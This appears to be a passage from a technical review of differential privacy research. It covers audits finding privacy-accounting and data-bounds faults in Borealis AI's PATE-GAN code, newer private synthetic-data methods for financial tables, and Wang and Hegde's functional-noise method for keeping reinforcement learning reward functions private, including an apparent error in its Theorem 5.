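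The auditors list two privacy faults in Borealis AI's code. One is in the moments accountant, which tracks how much of the privacy budget training has used. For each label, the accountant should add the smaller of two quantities, one of which is a logarithm. The code leaves out the logarithm, and because a positive number is always larger than its natural logarithm, the running total is too high. After 1,000 training rounds, it was about six times the total from one of the inventors' versions.

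This error should make the model more private than promised, because a total that is too high makes the budget seem to run out early, so training stops sooner. Correcting only the logarithm would let the model train longer at the same stated ε and could increase leakage.

The second fault helps explain why the model leaks anyway. The accountant covers only the teachers' votes, but the code also reads each column's minimum and maximum directly from the private data. Suppose a bank's highest-earning client makes $9 million and the next highest makes $2 million. If the generator's output is scaled to the range of the real incomes, an artificial client making $8 million shows that the top earner was in the data. Stopping the training early doesn't hide this. Both attacks were well suited to detecting it, since one looked at each column's minimum and maximum and the other used a target outside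 the range of the remaining records.

A data holder can avoid the problem by setting the ranges from public knowledge or by using part of the privacy budget to estimate them with added noise. SmartNoise can make these noisy estimates.

It is less clear how much of this leak comes from the toolbox. Borealis AI's version expects data the user has already scaled and doesn't convert its output back to the original units. The auditors added that scaling themselves, but they still list the unprotected bounds as a fault in Borealis AI's code.

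The bounds may not be the whole explanation either. SmartNoise has the missing logarithm but not the bounds fault, and it leaked heavily too. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in PATE-GAN's own privacy proof, which departs from the PATE proof it builds on. In an appendix, they point out several differences:

- The two papers define the noise setting in opposite ways, and their privacy costs differ by a factor of 2.
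- PATE charges less for votes with a clear majority, but only if the noise is sufficiently unlikely to overturn the result. PATE-GAN's proof omits this condition, so its ε could be too low.
- The final ε depends on the private data. PATE adds noise before releasing it, and PATE-GAN doesn't.

The auditors leave these differences for future work to resolve. In another appendix, they describe each implementation's algorithm and locate its faults by marking where it departs from the published one. Their evidence that Borealis AI's version leaks is strong, but they tested the code as released and didn't repair the faults one at a time, so nobody knows how much each one contributes.

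### Repairs, reuse and the models the audit left out

In June 2024, Ganev and colleagues reported the faults to the developers of all six implementations, with the relevant lines of code and possible fixes. They opened two issues in the toolbox's repository, one about the accountant and one about the data bounds and scaling. By February 2025, none of the six projects had fixed any of the faults. In September 2026, the toolbox's listing on the RBC Borealis site had no warning about the audit. It is worth checking whether those two issues have been resolved before using the toolbox's PATE-GAN.

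Other developers had made 29 copies of the toolbox's repository by April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. A separate package for private data generation, privgem, bases its Private-PGM model on the toolbox's code with minor changes, according to its Ecosyste.ms entry. Any error in the original code could have spread with the copies, though the PATE-GAN audit doesn't show that privgem's model is faulty.

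A second audit, *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024), tested two versions of DP-WGAN, a method the toolbox also includes, but not Borealis AI's code. One version had been entered in the NIST competition by its developers, and the other came from a library called Synthcity. The audit found a privacy violation in the competition version's rule for stopping training early. The Synthcity version took information about the data's format directly from the private records and reused random numbers. These faults are worth checking for in the toolbox, but the audit doesn't show that the toolbox has them.

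Neither audit covered IMLE, the only model in the toolbox that did well on either credit dataset. Its ε also depends on the accounting for micro-batches, which may understate the privacy loss.

### Newer work on private and financial tables

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) reports that methods based on marginals, such as Private-PGM, still lead on standard benchmarks, while GANs lag behind. One test used patterns that span many columns, which marginal methods handle poorly. The label depended on whether the number of columns with positive values was odd or even, so a model that missed a single column could do no better than chance. At ε = 1, every established method in the test was already at chance with five columns, while the paper's new method, Tab-PE, scored about 0.8. Tab-PE starts with random records and repeatedly alters them. Each real record votes for the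 artificial one nearest to it, much as in IMLE's matching, and the records with the highest noisy vote counts are kept. On a dataset with complex patterns, classifiers trained on Tab-PE's data were 49% accurate, against 40% for the best rival and 81% with real data. On simpler datasets, Tab-PE was about 1% behind the leading marginal method. Newer software also handles details such as data bounds more carefully. The *dpmm* library, which Ganev co-wrote, is designed so that the privacy guarantee covers the whole process from input to output.

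Financial data remains difficult to synthesize. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, tested newer neural generators on six datasets, including a 150,000-row version of Give Me Some Credit. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of distressed and other borrowers that a classifier identifies correctly, so their scores aren't comparable with Borealis AI's. On Give Me Some Credit, the score was only 0.594 with real data. With data from a private GAN, it was 0.541 at ε = 1, 0.633 at ε = 5 and 0.591 at ε = 10, although the GAN's average over all the datasets improved steadily as ε rose. At ε = 5, only 0.02% of the artificial borrowers from another private model were in distress, compared with 6.68% of the real ones. Membership inference attacks did little better than guessing, even against generators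 with no privacy protection, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that a low success rate doesn't prove privacy. Results from Annamalai and colleagues support this. For one marginal method with a promised ε of 4, the empirical ε was 0 when the attacker saw only the synthetic data and 3.10 when the attacker could inspect the trained model.

RBC staff have also worked on synthetic data outside the toolbox. *ClavaDDPM* (Pang, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator for linked tables, such as a bank's accounts and the loans attached to them. Two of its five authors, Lucy Liu and Stephanie Hazlewood, list the Royal Bank of Canada as their affiliation. The method groups similar accounts and their loans into clusters, then uses the cluster labels to guide a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic records in many small steps. Linked tables are closer to how a bank stores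 its data than the single tables in Borealis AI's tests. But the training adds no noise to protect privacy, so the method has no differential privacy guarantee. Pang and colleagues checked privacy only by measuring how close the synthetic records came to real ones. Annamalai and colleagues found that attacks based on this distance were ineffective at exposing leaks from private generators, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence of safety.

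## Keeping a reinforcement learner's reward function private

The toolbox protects the rows of an existing table. A reinforcement learner instead collects its data as it acts, and it produces a function. Wang and Hegde asked how to release that function without exposing the rewards used to train it.

### What a learned value function reveals

In a music service, for example, the state s is the information available at a given moment, such as the listener's age and the last few songs played. The action a is the next song. The reward r(s, a) measures how well the choice went, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. A discount factor γ (gamma), below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

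Q-learning does this by estimating a value function Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after playing song a in state s and choosing well from then on. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q in the next state, averaged over possible next states).

Training adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. Anyone who has the finished Q and knows how states follow one another can then solve the equation for the reward. If Q for an indie song is 9.1, the highest Q in the next state is 9 and γ is 0.9, the reward was 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1, so the listener liked the song. An attacker who sees only the policy can try inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

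In a blog post about the paper, RBC Borealis uses the thumbs-up example and says the method can hide a listener's devotion to indie music while the system still learns to personalise its recommendations. How far the method can do both depends on how neighbouring inputs are defined.

### Neighbouring reward functions

Wang and Hegde call two reward functions r and r′ neighbours if they differ by at most 1 for every state and action, written ‖r − r′‖∞ ≤ 1. Differential privacy then requires the released Q to have nearly the same distribution under either one.

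That is a far bigger change than one record. If every reward is 0 or 1, any two reward functions are neighbours, even if listeners love indie and hate jazz under one and do the reverse under the other. At ε = 0.9 (ignoring δ), no learner can pick the better of two songs more than 71% of the time in both cases, because e^0.9 ÷ (1 + e^0.9) is 0.71. The definition hides the whole audience's taste as well as any one listener's, which is more than personal privacy requires.

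A data holder can avoid the cap by using larger rewards, but this weakens the protection. If a thumbs-up is worth 10, completely reversing tastes takes ten neighbouring steps, and the limit on the probability ratio rises from e^0.9, about 2.5, to e^9, about 8,100. The stated ε is still 0.9, so it means little unless the data holder also reports the scale of the rewards.

### Why earlier methods didn't fit

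In 2016, Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup trained a private value function on a fixed set of trajectories, which are sequences of a learner's states, actions and rewards. Their privacy protection no longer holds when someone queries a state outside that set. When states are continuous, such as any number between 0 and 1, almost every query is for a new state.

Dividing the range into N cells and adding Gaussian noise to each one doesn't solve the problem, because the function can change in every cell at once. Its sensitivity therefore grows with √N, so a million cells need 1,000 times as much noise as a single cell.

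DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise to them, has a different problem because changing the reward function can change every reward in every batch. In ordinary training, neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which affects at most one of the B gradients in a batch. Wang and Hegde say DP-SGD therefore loses a factor of 1/B in the noise, so a batch of 64 needs 64 times as much noise.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, asked why the researchers didn't simply add noise to the rewards. They answered that this usually reduces performance more. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), however, reports that adding noise to the rewards was the more tractable of two methods for planning with several agents. The best place to add noise seems to depend on the problem.

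### Adding a random function

Wang and Hegde treat a whole function as one data point and hide it by adding a random function as noise. They draw the random function from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. The noise has standard deviation σ at each state, and the correlation between the noise at states x and y is e^(−β|x − y|). Nearby states therefore get similar noise, and a larger β makes the noise more jagged.

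Hall and colleagues showed in 2013 that this works like the ordinary Gaussian mechanism if sensitivity is measured with a norm that suits the noise. The norm used here depends on both a function's height and its slope. Common neural networks have limited slopes, so the norm of a change in Q stays finite however many states there are.

Training repeats these steps:

1. In the current state, take the action with the highest noisy Q.
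2. Observe the reward and the next state, and draw noise for every action there.
3. Compute a target from the Bellman equation, with noise included, and measure how far the noisy Q is from it.
4. After B such steps, update the network once.

The noise must be consistent, or an attacker could average it away by repeating a query. The algorithm therefore keeps a sorted list of the states it has seen and their noise values. For a new state, it draws a value that fits those already on the list. Answering N queries takes time proportional to N ln N, so maintaining the list takes little computation.

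The algorithm clears the list at intervals and starts a new random function each time. J is the total number of random functions it uses. The last line of the published algorithm returns Q without mentioning the noise, but the privacy proof covers Q with the noise added, so that is the version to release.

### Theorem 5

Each update costs some privacy, and the theorem gives the noise needed to cover all of them under composition. Let v = 4α(k + 1)/B, β = 1/v and C = (v² + v)L². The algorithm is

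(ε, δ + J × exp(−(2k − 8.68√β σ)²/2))-differentially private

for neighbouring reward functions, provided that 2k > 8.68√β σ and

σ ≥ √(2(T/B) × ln(e + ε/δ) × C) ÷ ε.

The other symbols are:

- T is the number of steps and B the batch size, so T/B is the number of updates.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- L is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope the value function can have.
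- k is an allowance for large noise. The proof assumes that the noise at two successive states differs by at most 2k, and the extra term in δ covers the chance that it doesn't.

The published theorem puts C outside the square root, which appears to be a mistake. In the proof, C is a limit on the square of the sensitivity, while Gaussian noise has to grow with the sensitivity itself. The last line of the proof has C under the root, as here. Since C is usually far below 1, the published version would add much less noise.

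Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, the batch size 64 and L = 1, with 1,000 updates, ε = 0.9, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a new random function for every update. Everything in the formula for σ except C comes to about 168, so σ = 168√(v² + v). Multiplying by √β gives 168√(1 + v), and the side condition becomes 2k > 1,457√(1 + v). The smallest whole number k that satisfies it is 746. Setting k = 750 leaves enough margin to make the extra term in δ negligible.

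| | C outside the root, as printed | C under the root, as in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| k | 41 | 750 |
| 2k, which must exceed the next row | 82 | 1,500 |
| 8.68√β σ | 75 | 1,491 |
| Noise σ | 0.44 | 37 |

Noise of 37 is very large when neighbouring rewards differ by at most 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the true values all lie between 0 and 10, so the noise would hide them. The noise is this large partly because the side condition allows for gaps of 40 standard deviations between two noise values. A sharper analysis could reduce k a great deal, but even k = 1, which breaks the condition, would give a σ of about 1.9.

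Noise of 0.44 doesn't provide the promised privacy, although it looks much more practical. With k = 41, the proof's accounting gives an ε of about 25 at this noise level, instead of 0.9.

### Performance in the experiments

Wang and Hegde tested the method on one small simulated task, with episodes of 50 steps and results averaged over 10 random seeds. They report returns (the total reward collected) only as learning curves. With more noise, the learner needed more samples to reach the same return. Drawing a new random function for every update worked best, and the learner usually got close to the best return, especially with σ below 0.4.

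They then compared their algorithm with three other methods at ε = 0.9 and ε = 0.45, with δ = 10⁻⁴. It clearly beat DP-SGD and a method by Venkitasubramaniam that perturbs the rewards. At ε = 0.45, neither of these two methods improved at all during training. The 2016 method by Balle and colleagues performed about as well as the new algorithm, but it doesn't satisfy this definition of privacy.

The noise levels that worked in the experiments are close to what the printed formula gives in the example above, and far below what the corrected formula gives. Unless the experiments used much smaller or far fewer updates, their true ε was probably well above the stated one. That would also make the comparison unfair, because the new method would have had less noise than its stated ε required.

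There is no performance guarantee for continuous states, where the Bellman equation may not even have a unique solution. The paper's utility theorem covers only a finite number of states, n, and a single random function kept throughout training (J = 1). It says the average error in the learned values is at most

2√2 σ ÷ (√(nπ) × (1 − γ)).

With σ = 37 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 59 for 100 states and 5.9 for 10,000. If the true values lie between 0 and 10, the limit for 100 states is useless. More training also makes the limit worse, because σ grows with the square root of the number of updates.

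Wang and Hegde emphasise that the limit falls to zero as n grows. This limit can't include the noise on the released function, which moves each value by about 0.8σ on average regardless of the number of states. At best, the theorem describes the values without that noise.

### Reconstructing rewards from private policies

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could still recover the rewards. They trained eight kinds of private learner, one of them using Wang and Hegde's public code, on 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The attacker knew the layout and the finished policy, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a simple set of rewards that would make the policy optimal. If the privacy methods work, a smaller ε should leave the reconstructed rewards further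 from the real ones.

For all eight learners, the distance showed no clear trend between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, or even with no privacy at all. The graphs for functional noise were flat, and its returns were much lower than those of the other methods. However, FrozenLake has a finite number of states, so it doesn't test functional noise's main advantage.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that a private policy doesn't protect the rewards, but their evidence is too weak to support so firm a conclusion. For the deep learners, ε = 0.1 required noise with a standard deviation of 94,229, compared with 1 at ε = 10. A policy trained with that much noise should contain almost no information about the rewards. If the attack did as well against it as against an unprotected policy, it probably recovered little from either, at least by these distance measures. Some reconstructions showed recognisable features,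 though, such as a bar of obstacles, so the attack wasn't useless.

The repeat runs are also oddly similar. In the examples Prakash and colleagues plot, the variance of each reconstructed reward across runs was only about 10⁻¹⁹, although the training noise was random. They fixed the random seed, so the repeats may have been copies of one another. The study is a good reason to test reward privacy directly, but it doesn't refute Theorem 5.

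A successful policy has to reveal something about the reward function. For example, an agent that walks straight to the goal shows where the goal is. The survey *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another approach, which starts from a trained Q-function and produces a policy that is deliberately hard to reverse-engineer.

### Protecting states and actions as well

Theorem 5 covers only rewards. Wang and Hegde leave the visited states unprotected, though they acknowledge that these can reveal a user's age, gender or occupation. The NeurIPS meta-review pointed out that Balle and colleagues had used a stricter definition, which also covers changes in states and actions.

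*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs what a learner observed and did from its training updates. The attack recovered the actions almost perfectly, and the images with a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range. Trimming or slightly rounding the updates did not prevent substantial leakage. The attacker needs access to the updates, so the threat is greatest when several parties train a model together.

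The analysis is also limited to states described by a single number, whereas describing a bank client or a music listener takes many. Wang and Hegde explain how to extend the noise to more dimensions, but the noise level then needs recalculating, and the fast method of generating the noise may no longer work. Their guarantee also fails for learners that use rewards directly when updating a separate policy, unless the policy gets its own noise.

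Newer work mostly protects a person's whole trajectory. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, say that Wang and Hegde's notion of privacy differs from differential privacy. Both use the same inequality, but Wang and Hegde apply it to neighbouring reward functions instead of datasets that differ in one person's data. Rio and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one user's entire trajectory of states, actions and rewards. They clip the policy's updates and add noise to them, much as DP-SGD does, and use each trajectory for only one update so that its privacy loss doesn't build up. They report a limited loss of performance at realistic privacy budgets, on harder tasks than earlier private learners had attempted. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same trajectory-level privacy to learning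 from stored data.

*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) is a theoretical study of protecting both trajectories and reward functions. It uses joint differential privacy, which limits how much one user's data can affect the actions recommended to everyone else. Over K episodes, the main term in the upper bound on lost reward grows as K^(3/4), the same rate as without privacy. Privacy adds terms that grow as K^(5/8) and K^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the larger of these is 18% of the main term after a million episodes and 10% after a hundred million, so the relative effect of privacy shrinks slowly. The result applies to problems with a linear structure, so it does not cover neural networks like the one Wang and Hegde trained.
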